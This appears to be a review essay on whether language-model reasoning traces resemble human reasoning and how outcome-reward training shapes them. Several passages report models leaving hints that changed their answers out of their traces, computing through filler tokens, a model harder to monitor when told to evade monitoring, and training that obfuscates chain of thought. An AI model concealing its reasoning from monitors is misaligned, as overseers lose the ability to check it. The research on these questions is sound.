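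In one of the researchers' examples, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." An earlier sentence had already mentioned 60 metres, but the one that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". A reader who chose the sentence mentioning 60 metres would have had a sensible idea of where the number came from, though it was also in the original question. The test measured what made the model write the later sentence at that point. But the instructions explained this, and participants could see what the model wrote after the deletion, so misunderstanding the task is unlikely to account for all their errors.

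## Whether the written trace reflects the computation behind it

All three measures use some feature of a reasoning trace as evidence about the model's reasoning process. If the trace is unfaithful, human-like steps show only that the model writes the way people talk. Length-time alignment can still be valid evidence when the text is misleading, but not when the text continues long after the model has settled on its answer. Researchers test for these problems by planting a hint in the question, replacing the trace with meaningless text, corrupting the traces used in training, or cutting a trace short.

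### Hints that the trace leaves out

By 2023, researchers had found that a suggested answer in a prompt could change a language model's answer without appearing in its explanation. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models for this effect. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option. For example, hints attributed that option to a Stanford professor, to the model's own answer in an earlier conversation, or to a stolen answer key. A hint counted as influential only if the model switched to the hinted option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the model acknowledged in its trace that it had relied on the hint.

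The five hints given in words changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. It was 79.4% for the stolen answer key hint, 53.9% for the professor hint, and 35.5% for the hint about the model's own supposed earlier answer.

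These percentages depend heavily on the procedure. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of influential hints in Young's experiment but 39% in a similar one in 2025. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), reports 69.7% to 82.6% for the same cases, depending on how strictly the classifier defines acknowledgement. The results varied most for hints that gave a professor's view, where a method that starts with a keyword search gave 97.3%. The model apparently mentions the professor in nearly every trace, but often doesn't treat the professor's view as a reason for its answer.

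Some of the unacknowledged cases may be due to chance, because a model might have changed its answer on a second attempt even without the hint. If 2% of the 29,880 runs with these hints switched to the hinted option by chance, that would be about 600 cases, or up to a fifth of the 3,115 unacknowledged ones.

The steps in a trace can be true even if it leaves out a hint. People also leave out influences on their choices. The shoppers who preferred the stockings on the right never mentioned their position. Young tested only models, so we can't tell whether people thinking aloud would credit the professor more often than the models did. All the hints were misleading, which may also matter. Young cites an experiment on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

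### Dots instead of steps

A model does about as much calculation at a dot as at a meaningful word, so it could in principle use a row of dots to work on a problem. In 2023, replacing the trace with dots didn't help commercial models, but by 2025 stronger models had begun to benefit from filler without special training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) found the effect in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, with filler between the question and the answer and no other working allowed. On small systems of equations, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Neither is a reasoning model, but Kimi K2.5, which is one, improved from 31% to 46% with its written reasoning switched off.

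Brauer and colleagues then translated the model's internal state at each dot into the number it most strongly favoured. To answer one question, a model had to retrieve the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6) and add them. On questions like this, the first number tended to show up at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers were still there but the sum was missing.

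To check that the model used this information, they copied its stored states at the dots from one problem into another. On a task with one fact to retrieve and one number to add, the copying moved the first problem's answer from 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates. The model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

None of the three measures would pick up this work. A coder would find no steps, a judge would have nothing to rate, and a fixed row of dots has the same length for every problem, so its length can't track how long people take. But filler shows what a model can do without written steps, not that written steps play no part in the computation when they are present. When Brauer and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 write out its working for the equations, each intermediate value appeared in the model's internal state just before the model wrote it. A faithful trace should show this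 pattern, although these derivations were short and in a fixed format.

Extra calculation may not explain every gain from filler. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 frontier models and found gains of up to 13 percentage points, less than ordinary written reasoning achieves. All 17 kinds of filler helped Qwen3-235B count variables in code, but none helped it with multi-step arithmetic. On one multiplication test, filler still helped when the researchers blocked the filler positions from receiving information from the question. The model can't have been working on the question at those positions, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention.

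### Training on the wrong traces

Researchers can also ask whether a trace has to make sense for a model to learn from it. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) describe their experiments with models that learned to find paths through mazes. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm with fixed rules, so a program could check every step a model wrote. The validity of a trace was only loosely correlated with the correctness of the path, especially on mazes unlike those in training.

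The researchers then paired each training maze with the trace from a different maze. Models trained entirely on these swapped traces still solved new mazes with high accuracy, and accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped traces. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern in the traces matters more than their meaning. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion after training models on corrupted traces, but says that researchers studying a model's internals may still find its traces interpretable.

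Trace length was also unreliable on mazes unlike those in training. A model trained on complex mazes often wrote extremely long traces when the start and goal lay in open space, where A* would need very little computation. Some filled the model's entire context window, the most text it can handle at once.

These experiments show that a model can learn to give right answers after meaningless traces, as the question-answering models in Bhambri and colleagues' study did after training on the wrong facts. They don't show whether a model trained on meaningful traces ignores their content. To find that out, researchers have to change the trace while the model is using it.

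### Cutting a trace short

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, cut reasoning traces from three Qwen3 models and two gpt-oss models after 10% of the tokens, 20% and so on, and made the model answer a multiple-choice question immediately. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the models got 31% to 42% right without a trace and 49% to 73% with the whole one. Accuracy rose fastest in the last 40% of the trace. The researchers also replaced the traces with other text of the same length.

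| Text given to the model | Change in accuracy compared with no trace, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Its own full trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Its own trace with the tokens shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| A trace from a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

The ranges cover all five models on two sets of questions. Swapped traces removed nearly all the benefit and sometimes did harm. The maze models could cope with swapped traces, but they had been trained on them, whereas Qwen3 and gpt-oss had not. These reasoning models therefore depend on the content of their traces. This doesn't rule out the scaffolding described in Hu's letter, because a bad argument could also sway the answer.

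Even a useful trace may continue after the model has settled on an answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. In DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, the probes could often identify the answer long before a monitor that read only the text, especially on easy recall questions. By contrast, the paper describes the models' work on hard GPQA Diamond questions as genuine reasoning. Stopping the models once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of tokens on the easier set and up to 30% on the harder one, with similar accuracy.

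Token counts can therefore greatly overstate the work on easy problems, which is a problem for length-time alignment. The findings are more favorable for coding traces for backtracking and "aha" moments, which occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probes showed a large shift in the model's expected answer. This suggests that such phrases often accompany real changes of direction, although the phrase and the shift may occur at different points in the response.

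How much a model needs its trace is not, on its own, a good measure of the trace's faithfulness. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested one such measure on two models and found that the more faithful one changed its answers less when the researchers removed its trace. This could happen, for example, when a model writes a faithful trace for a problem it could also solve without one. Vankov and colleagues' finding that gpt-oss-120b hardly needed its traces on most tasks is therefore better evidence about effort than about faithfulness.

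Traces may become less revealing as models improve. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests where it was told to evade monitoring, partly because it can solve problems in fewer written steps. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls for auditing methods that examine more than the trace. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 often reasons about being graded but doesn't always write that reasoning down.

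### What resemblance to scratch work can show

Kambhampati and colleagues use such results to argue against reading traces as thought. A trace full of "hmm" and "wait a minute" looks like human scratch work, but a model trained on human writing could pick up these phrases as a routine, so they are little evidence of whether it uses the text as people use theirs. A person may say "aha" because their thinking has suddenly changed, but Kambhampati and colleagues argue that when a model writes it, the only change is one more token in the model's input.

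They also describe an experiment in which seeing a trace made people trust an answer more, whether or not the answer was correct. They ask whether the trace leads to the answer in any logical sense, and don't try to settle whether the reasoning is human-like, which they consider hard to pin down.

This is a serious objection to step plausibility, as is Floridi and colleagues' point about learning from human texts. The point about "aha" is less convincing. The word adds only one token, but it may be a sign of a change the model had already computed. Boppana and colleagues found such changes in nearly all the responses with "aha" moments.

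Human verbal reports are incomplete too, yet psychologists learn a lot from them, so omissions alone don't make a written trace useless. However, psychologists also have Ericsson and Simon's theory of which thoughts reach speech, and they have checked reports against what people did. The equivalent evidence for models is recent and patchy. On Brauer and colleagues' equations, the written values matched the internal ones, but on easy recall questions, much of the text came after the answer was settled. For now, it seems reasonable to rely on a trace only for the kinds of problem on which someone has tested it.

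### Fitting one model of choice to people and machines

Researchers can avoid relying on the trace by comparing the choices of people and models. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, had people and language models play a game with four buttons. Each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red 50% of the time. Players press one button per round for two to 15 rounds, then say which button is biased. Up to three buttons are blocked in each round.

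The best strategy follows from Bayes' rule. Each red from a button multiplies its weight relative to the others by 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, and each green multiplies it by 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2. All four buttons start at 25%. One red from button A raises its probability to 1.8 / (1.8 + 3), or 37.5%, while one green lowers it to 0.2 / (0.2 + 3), or about 6%. An ideal player always presses the most probable button available, names the most probable one at the end, and wins 67.8% of games.

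To separate gathering evidence from using it, the researchers calculated how often each player would have won with the same button presses but an ideal final choice. People lost 1.5 percentage points through their button presses and 5.8 through their final choices, while models using extended reasoning lost 5.1 and 2.9. The totals are close, at 7.3 and 8.0, so win rates alone would not have shown that people lost more through their final choices and models lost more through their button presses.

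Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the loss from final choices by 10.9 points but the loss from presses by only 3.0. Yet gpt-oss-20b wrote more for the pressing rounds (about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens) than for the final choice (2,000 to 5,000), which is another reason for caution about token counts.

Guiomar and colleagues then fitted the same equations to everyone's choices. One parameter, β, describes memory. When β is positive, evidence from n rounds ago counts only e^(−βn) times as much as the latest evidence, and when it is negative, early evidence counts most. Another parameter, κ, describes how decisively a player acts on their beliefs. With perfect memory and no favourite button, the rule for the final choice is:

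P(naming button k) = pₖ^κ / Σ pⱼ^κ

Here pₖ is the probability that button k is biased, and the sum runs over all four buttons. Suppose A has a probability of 70% and the others have 10% each. A player with κ = 1 names A 70% of the time, while a player with κ = 2 names it 94% of the time (0.49 / 0.52).

Extended reasoning usually moved β towards zero and raised κ, which brought the models closer to both people and the ideal player. The models may therefore have become more human-like only by playing better. The difference in pressing is more informative because it remains between players who win about equally often. Training on human choices didn't remove this difference either. Versions of Centaur, the model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, performed near chance.

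The fitted equations get closer to Marr's algorithmic level than win rates do, because they describe how evidence turns into a choice. But they don't identify the steps, since many procedures could produce the same β and κ. The researchers found some internal support in gpt-oss-20b. In one game, the evidence switched from favouring button C to favouring A. The model's internal state followed a few rounds later at high reasoning effort but stayed near C at low effort. This is a correlation in a single example game, so it doesn't show that the model used those states to choose.

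### Shared errors and the parts that produce them

Errors are another source of evidence that doesn't require a trace. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Zach Studdiford and Gary Lupyan gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenarios with two possible endings. In one, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the coffee gets either warmer or colder. People chose the correct answer, colder, 79% of the time, but less than 1% of the time when stew replaced the coffee. Across problem categories, human accuracy correlated at 0.89 with how strongly the model gemma-4-12b favoured the correct answer. When 70 other people retried questions they had got wrong, they tended to repeat their mistakes, so carelessness can't explain most of the errors.

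The researchers then looked for the cause in the models' attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Some heads responded mainly to irrelevant content, such as whether a painting or a mountain was north of Ali, and others to the relation itself, such as north or south. Across 15 models, switching off the content-sensitive heads reduced the match with people much more than switching off the others. Switching off the content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more, so general damage to the models may explain part of the reduced match.

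Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on matching patterns. They tested this explanation in the models with an intervention, but inferred it for people from behaviour. The established similarity is therefore in outputs, including errors. It also concerns fairly immediate answers more than extended reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were right 90% and 87% of the time, compared with 71% for people, and matched human responses less well.

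### Predicting brain activity during games

Researchers can look inside people too, using brain scans. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 adults, scanned while learning simple video games whose rules they had to discover, with eight reasoning models playing text versions. People and the reasoning models had similar distributions of steps before a first win. On a logarithmic measure of difference from the human distribution, where 0 means identical, DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 0.28, while two systems trained on the games by reinforcement learning scored over 3. But people needed a median of 32 steps to win a level again, compared with 45 to 88 for the models. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, including its detours.

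The researchers showed the models recordings of the human games and used the models' internal states to predict activity in the brain scans. In visual areas, the best models' predictions correlated with the measured activity at about 0.07 to 0.10, compared with less than 0.015 for the reinforcement learning systems. Untrained copies of the models also did much worse, so the match depends on what the models had learned. A correlation of 0.10 explains only 1% of the variance. The noise ceiling was hard to estimate because every person played a different game, so it's unclear how much of the explainable activity the models predicted.

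The researchers took each internal state before the model had written anything. The predictions barely changed when the researchers gave the models more information about how such games work or removed most of the game's history. Botos and colleagues therefore attribute the match to how models and brains represent the current state of the game, not to planning or reasoning. Marr's algorithmic level includes both representations and the procedure that operates on them, and this result is evidence only about the representations. It also doesn't show that models and brains are alike at the level of implementation.

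*Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026) moves a little closer to reasoning by comparing models prompted to reason about a game with models prompted to act in it, and relating both to different parts of the cortex. Comparing the reasoning itself would mean letting a model think and play while matching each moment to a person's brain activity. This is difficult in practice because, as Botos and colleagues point out, a model choosing its own moves soon faces different game situations from the person in the scanner.

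## What outcome reward does to each measure

Almost all the evidence so far comes from finished models, so it can't show why their traces ever resemble human reasoning. Outcome-reward training, also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), doesn't reward a model for taking as long as a person or for writing the steps a person would take. Any resemblance must come from the text the model learned from, other stages of training, or the problems themselves.

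### One round of training

DeepSeek trained R1 with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In each round, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, traces included. A program checks the final answers and gives each solution a reward of 1 or 0. The next step is to calculate how much better each solution did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

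Training then makes every token in a solution slightly more likely if the solution's advantage is positive, and slightly less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model attempts 42 − 86 eight times, and two solutions end in −44 and six in 44. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.6. If one correct trace computed 86 − 42 and negated the result, and the other began with irrelevant remarks about the weather, every token in both would get the same advantage of 1.7. Over many rounds of training, habits become more common if they tend to accompany correct answers and rarer if they tend to accompany errors. A habit that makes no difference becomes more or less common by chance.

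If all eight solutions are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore mostly shapes traces on problems that the model sometimes solves. Once the model always solves 42 − 86, its trace for that problem depends on habits it picks up from harder ones. This may be one reason DeepSeek-R1 writes so much about sentences that people find easy.

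### What holds traces near human text

Pretraining has the strongest hold. A model can only reinforce solutions that it actually writes, and at first it writes in the ways it learned from human text. Developers often add example traces, using supervised fine-tuning to give the model a readable style before reinforcement begins. They can also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

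objective = average reward − β × D(current model ‖ starting model)

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(p / q) over text that the current model writes, where p is the probability the current model gives that text and q is the probability the starting model gave it. If a word's probability has risen from 0.05 to 0.5, using that word adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the text's ln(p / q). The penalty keeps the model close to the starting model, so it helps with human-likeness only if the starting model wrote like a person. For R1, DeepSeek added a more specific language-consistency reward, equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the intended language.

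Outcome reward gives no credit for readable steps, so a model loses no reward by dropping words that a reader needs but it doesn't. A length penalty, which subtracts a little reward for each token, encourages the model to drop them.

Given these mechanics, outcome reward should affect each measure differently. In the comparison with think-aloud records, behaviours that help the model reach correct answers, such as checking and backtracking, should become more common, whether or not people use them as much. Remarks like "I am not good at this" should remain only because the model learned them from human text.

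Outcome reward should produce positive length-time alignment even without any human data in training. Short traces tend to fail on hard problems, so training makes them less likely there, while on easy problems short and long traces get the same reward. Traces should therefore be longer on hard problems but still contain plenty of unnecessary text on easy ones. Step plausibility should hardly change on problems the model can already solve with a method it learned from people, and should fall on problems where it has to find a new method.

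### The gain in length-time alignment

The obvious test of the second prediction is to compare DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a conventional model that developers trained from the same pretrained base.

| Study | Problems | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Varda and colleagues | the original tasks | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Hu and colleagues | six of those tasks | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Arthur | abduction | 0.33 | 0.20 |

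R1 has the higher correlation each time, but the first two rows use the same human times, and the difference in Arthur's data was not significant. With 160 problems and a correlation of 0.20 for V3, R1 would have needed about 0.40 to reach significance, so the test could only have detected a large difference. Arthur also used a formula for independent correlations, although both models were tested on the same problems and compared with the same human times. A test that allowed for this might have been more sensitive. Most likely, R1 does match people somewhat better, and V3 already had most of the alignment.

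Even if we were certain that R1 and V3 differed, that wouldn't show what outcome reward does by itself, because R1's training had several stages. According to Marjanović and colleagues, DeepSeek first trained a preliminary model, R1-Zero, from the V3 base using rewards for correct answers and for the required format. It then fine-tuned a new model on example traces, trained it further with reinforcement learning, and used it to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples. Finally, it fine-tuned the V3 base on these and 200,000 other examples, then applied reinforcement learning, this time partly with learned rewards for helpfulness and safety.

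R1-Zero would be a much better test of outcome reward than R1, because it had no example traces to copy. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training as its accuracy improved. That growth doesn't show whether trace length tracks human times, since doubling every trace would not change the correlation. Neither Arthur nor Hu and colleagues tested R1-Zero against human times.

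### Copying a teacher's traces

Hu and colleagues tested whether alignment survives distillation. On the six tasks, they compared 14 models: R1, V3, six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and six instruction-tuned models of the same families and sizes as the distilled ones.

| Models | Average length-time alignment | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 0.64 | 96% |
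| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 | 96% |
| Six instruction-tuned models | 0.53 | 86% |
| Six distilled students | 0.34 | 90% |

The paper reports 97.2% for R1, but R1's six task scores average 96.2%. The students, which were trained to imitate R1, were more accurate than the instruction-tuned models but matched human times less well (p = 0.011). Their traces were about as long as R1's on average, but their pattern of long and short traces within each task correlated with R1's at only 0.32. The instruction-tuned models, which were not trained to imitate R1, reached 0.39, although this difference was not significant (p = 0.09).

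The researchers conclude that human-like effort is "an emergent property of active reinforcement". The drop from 0.53 to 0.34 is good evidence that this kind of imitation harms alignment, because size can't explain it. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement creates alignment. R1 has 671 billion parameters and the largest student has 70 billion, so the gap between teacher and students could come from size. The study included no small model trained by reinforcement to test this.

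Results from other models make size a less likely explanation. GPT-OSS-20B is smaller than the two largest students, which have 32 and 70 billion parameters, yet it matched people better than R1 did on Arthur's problems. Hu and Wang found positive correlations for it on all six tasks.

A model therefore doesn't need to be as big as R1 to match human times. But OpenAI hasn't published the full training recipe for GPT-OSS, so we can't attribute its good match to outcome reward either.

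The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate reinforcement from imitation. DeepSeek fine-tuned the students on the same 800,000 examples as R1, so R1 had also been trained to imitate these traces before its last round of reinforcement. V3 scores 0.56 and the instruction-tuned models score 0.53 without R1's long traces, which leaves little for reinforcement to explain.

Reinforcement compares many solutions by the same model, so filler that doesn't help gains nothing on average, whereas a student trained by imitation has to reproduce whatever filler its examples contain. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that imitation fails because it weights every token equally, so a student can't tell filler from a crucial step. But equal weighting doesn't distinguish imitation from reinforcement, because GRPO also gives every token in a solution the same advantage.

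They also propose a "Linear Inflation Law", by which distillation multiplies a model's tokens per correct answer by about 2.44. Multiplying every trace length by the same constant wouldn't change the correlation, so a constant multiplier can't explain the drop. The law comes from each model's averages and doesn't show what happened on individual problems. Part of the drop could be noise, since the researchers ran each model only once, at temperature 0. If the students' lengths vary more by chance than R1's, noise would lower their correlations more. Training one small model with reinforcement learning and a copy of it by distillation, then running each many times, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

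### Mixed languages and unreadable traces

R1-Zero is the best-known case of traces moving away from ordinary text. Its traces switched between languages, notably English and Chinese, and were hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek collected thousands of example traces, including some by R1-Zero that human annotators had corrected, and added the language-consistency reward. The reward made traces more readable but slightly lowered performance. R1's traces may therefore sound human partly because of the annotators.

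Language mixing can be human-like, since bilingual people also switch languages. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) makes this point and leaves open whether mixing counts as drift. A judge who speaks only English would still mark down a step written in Chinese, even if its content were ordinary.

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their traces, then wrote coherent answers. Claude models' traces were more legible. Sullivan and Koller report that removing the illegible parts considerably harmed performance in Jose's tests, so the models apparently made some use of them.

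The R1 result may partly reflect the provider that hosted the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran Jose's code with a different provider and got an average illegibility score of 2.30 instead of 4.30. No trace scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original. A comment on the post describes similar trouble reproducing the result. Until someone explains the difference, the R1 figure is poor evidence about training.

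Examples from OpenAI's models don't depend on that test. A contributor to the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and argues that o3 drifted into this style because nothing rewarded it for writing like a person. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a GPT-5 trace with fragments such as "Ear illusions." Another participant in the discussion compares such traces to private notes, which fits clipped phrases better than repeated words, since repetition saves no space.

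Drift doesn't always make text shorter. Sullivan and Koller give an example of the style that users call "Claudish", after Anthropic's models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." The plain version, "Only owners can merge", is shorter. This example isn't from a trace, but it suggests that compression can't explain every odd habit.

### How far a trace can drift

Sullivan and Koller also studied drift mathematically. They define a model's language drift as the KL divergence between what people would write in response to a prompt, both trace and answer, and what the model would write, averaged over prompts. They prove three results:

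- Outcome reward sets no upper limit on drift.
- Supervised fine-tuning does set a limit, because the model has to stay close to a fixed set of examples.
- For any limit on drift, a model that drifts further can earn a higher expected reward.

The first result follows from the mechanics above, since the reward ignores the trace. The third doesn't show that accurate models must write unreadable traces. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their proof can come entirely from the answers. Suppose 5% of people answer 44 to 42 − 86. As a model's probability of giving that wrong answer approaches zero, its divergence from people grows without limit, even if every step it writes is ordinary. The proof also doesn't establish how much drift a practical level of accuracy requires.

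Their experiment is more informative about traces. They expected drift mainly on novel tasks, where a model can't succeed just by doing more of what it already does. They trained three small pretrained models on school mathematics problems, by outcome reward and by supervised fine-tuning, with five runs of each. To measure legibility, they gave other small models part of a trace, without the question, and checked how often those models predicted the answer the trace led to.

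| Model | Accuracy before training | After outcome reward | After fine-tuning | Difference in legibility at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20% | 79% | 63% | +0.01 |

A negative difference means that outcome reward produced less legible traces than fine-tuning did. Qwen was the exception. Before training, it had often answered correctly but then kept going and invented more questions, so about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more, and their traces became less legible than they did with fine-tuning.

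This fits the prediction for step plausibility, but with only three models, Qwen could differ for some other reason. The legibility test also favours traces that repeat the numbers in the question, and its reader, a model with a billion parameters, may fail to follow traces that a person could. The researchers used DAPO, a variant of GRPO without the penalty for drifting from the original model, so the model might have drifted less with that penalty.

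Separate runs of the same model also diverged. Llama and Gemma models trained by outcome reward were worse at reading each other's traces than the fine-tuned versions were. Random habits that don't affect the reward would produce this divergence. Because runs differ, a single one is a small sample for judging how outcome reward affects a model's style.

### No record of the change during training

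The most direct evidence would come from comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. No published study appears to track how human-like a model's reasoning is across checkpoints on any of the three measures.

The closest work, *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025), doesn't compare models with people. Over 100 rounds of reinforcement, it tracks trace length, the correctness of traces and answers, and accuracy without reasoning. It describes a pattern in which reasoning shrinks as competence grows. People also have less to say as a skill becomes automatic, so it would be worthwhile to compare the models with learners at several stages of practice.

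In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) compared models with people before and after post-training, but not during it. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. They measured the probability each model gave to these responses. Reasoning models did worse than the pretrained models they came from by an average of 0.14 standard deviations, and instruction-tuned models did worse by 0.11. Across all kinds of post-training, the declines were largest in reasoning and psycholinguistics.

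These effects are small and concern answers. Binz and colleagues scored each human response directly in the experiment's transcript, without having the models write a trace first. The finished reasoning models had also received training other than outcome reward. A study could separate the training stages by giving every checkpoint the same problems and comparing the results with human times and think-aloud records.

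### When the measures disagree

Training can change length-time alignment without changing the other two measures, or the reverse, because length-time alignment ignores the content of a trace. The five invented problems used to explain the correlation had traces of 64 to 1,024 tokens. If training cut every trace to a quarter of its length by replacing sentences with private abbreviations, the correlation with human time would stay at 0.70, but raters would find almost no plausible steps and a coder would have little to mark.

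Distillation can do the reverse. The smallest model distilled from R1 divides its tokens among reading, planning, checking and so on much as R1 does, but the distilled models as a group match human times poorly. Fine-tuning easily copies R1's wording and routine, but a model that doesn't share R1's difficulties won't necessarily slow down in the same places.

Outcome reward can make a model's answers less human-like without doing the same to its trace length. R1 matches human times somewhat better than V3, while Binz and colleagues found that reasoning models predict human responses less well than their pretrained versions. Both can happen because rewarding correctness removes human errors from the answers, but harder problems still need more steps, so trace length can continue to rise with human time.

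### Training for short or readable traces

Outcome reward at least doesn't train the model to score well on these measures. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that developers should design training that directly targets the quality of the reasoning. If they do, a good score will be weaker evidence of how the model reasons when it isn't rewarded for looking human.

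According to Nous Research, developers of closed models such as OpenAI's have optimised them to use fewer tokens and cut costs. The effect on length-time alignment depends on the method. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each token subtracts 0.0001. A 500-token check then lowers the reward by 0.05. The check is worthwhile on a hard problem where it raises the chance of success from 0.40 to 0.50, but not on an easy one where it raises the chance from 0.97 to 0.98. The penalty would therefore remove needless text from easy problems first, and could make the model's effort more like a person's, because people also have reason to save time. A fixed cap would shorten only the longest traces and reduce the differences in length between hard problems. Marjanović and colleagues rewarded a model for keeping within a token budget and found a trade-off with accuracy.

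Rewards for readable traces have a similar problem. A model could learn to write a tidy, human-looking account while doing the work some other way. Developers may cause this unintentionally. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* studied models trained to give safe-looking outputs, with no reward for the trace itself. Their traces came to look safe too, both because the models generalized from safe-looking outputs to safe-looking traces and because a safe-looking trace made a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforced both. Rewarding friendly, conversational answers could plausibly make traces sound more human in the same way.

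Training on human data can also produce a resemblance that generalises. Centaur, which was trained on people's choices, predicted responses on unseen tasks 0.28 standard deviations better than its starting model, so it is more useful for predicting behaviour. But if developers trained a model on human solution times, a high length-time correlation would mainly show that the training had worked, as with the program that looks up times in a table.

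### Where the human yardstick runs out

All three measures need people and models to attempt the same problems in a comparable way, which gets harder as models improve. On the six tasks, people averaged 85.5% and R1 about 96%. On the relational problems, people got 28% wrong. Unless researchers exclude incorrect attempts, the human averages include time people spent confused or guessing, which has no counterpart in a model with perfect accuracy. Harder problems would help, but fewer people could solve them, so the human data would come from an increasingly unusual group.

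When developers hide the reasoning traces, as OpenAI did with o1, researchers can measure only token counts, which are also what developers have most reason to reduce. If researchers rate a published summary instead, they are judging the work of whatever wrote the summary rather than the trace itself.

Some models stop writing traces altogether. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers came with explanations but no separate trace. Complete traces quickly became rarer, although the models often still gave good answers. The cause was supervised fine-tuning, not outcome reward, but empty traces create the same measurement problems whatever causes them. An empty trace has no steps to rate, and the logarithm of its length is undefined. A researcher who excludes problems with empty traces keeps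 only those on which the model still writes a trace, and these may not be typical.

Comparison with humans fails most completely on problems that no person has solved. Sullivan and Koller mention the unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, which AI has helped to disprove. Before that, there was no human solution time to compare with the length of a trace, and a think-aloud record could only have shown someone failing. They argue that the typical human trace on such problems leads to a wrong answer, so a model that succeeds has to write something different or use the same words with a different meaning.

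That difference may lie in only a few steps. A proof that nobody had thought of can consist mostly of algebra that any mathematician would do next. Researchers could give experts individual steps from the proof as separate problems, then compare their times and think-aloud records with the model's reasoning on those steps. They would still have no human data to compare with the model's choice of which steps to attempt.
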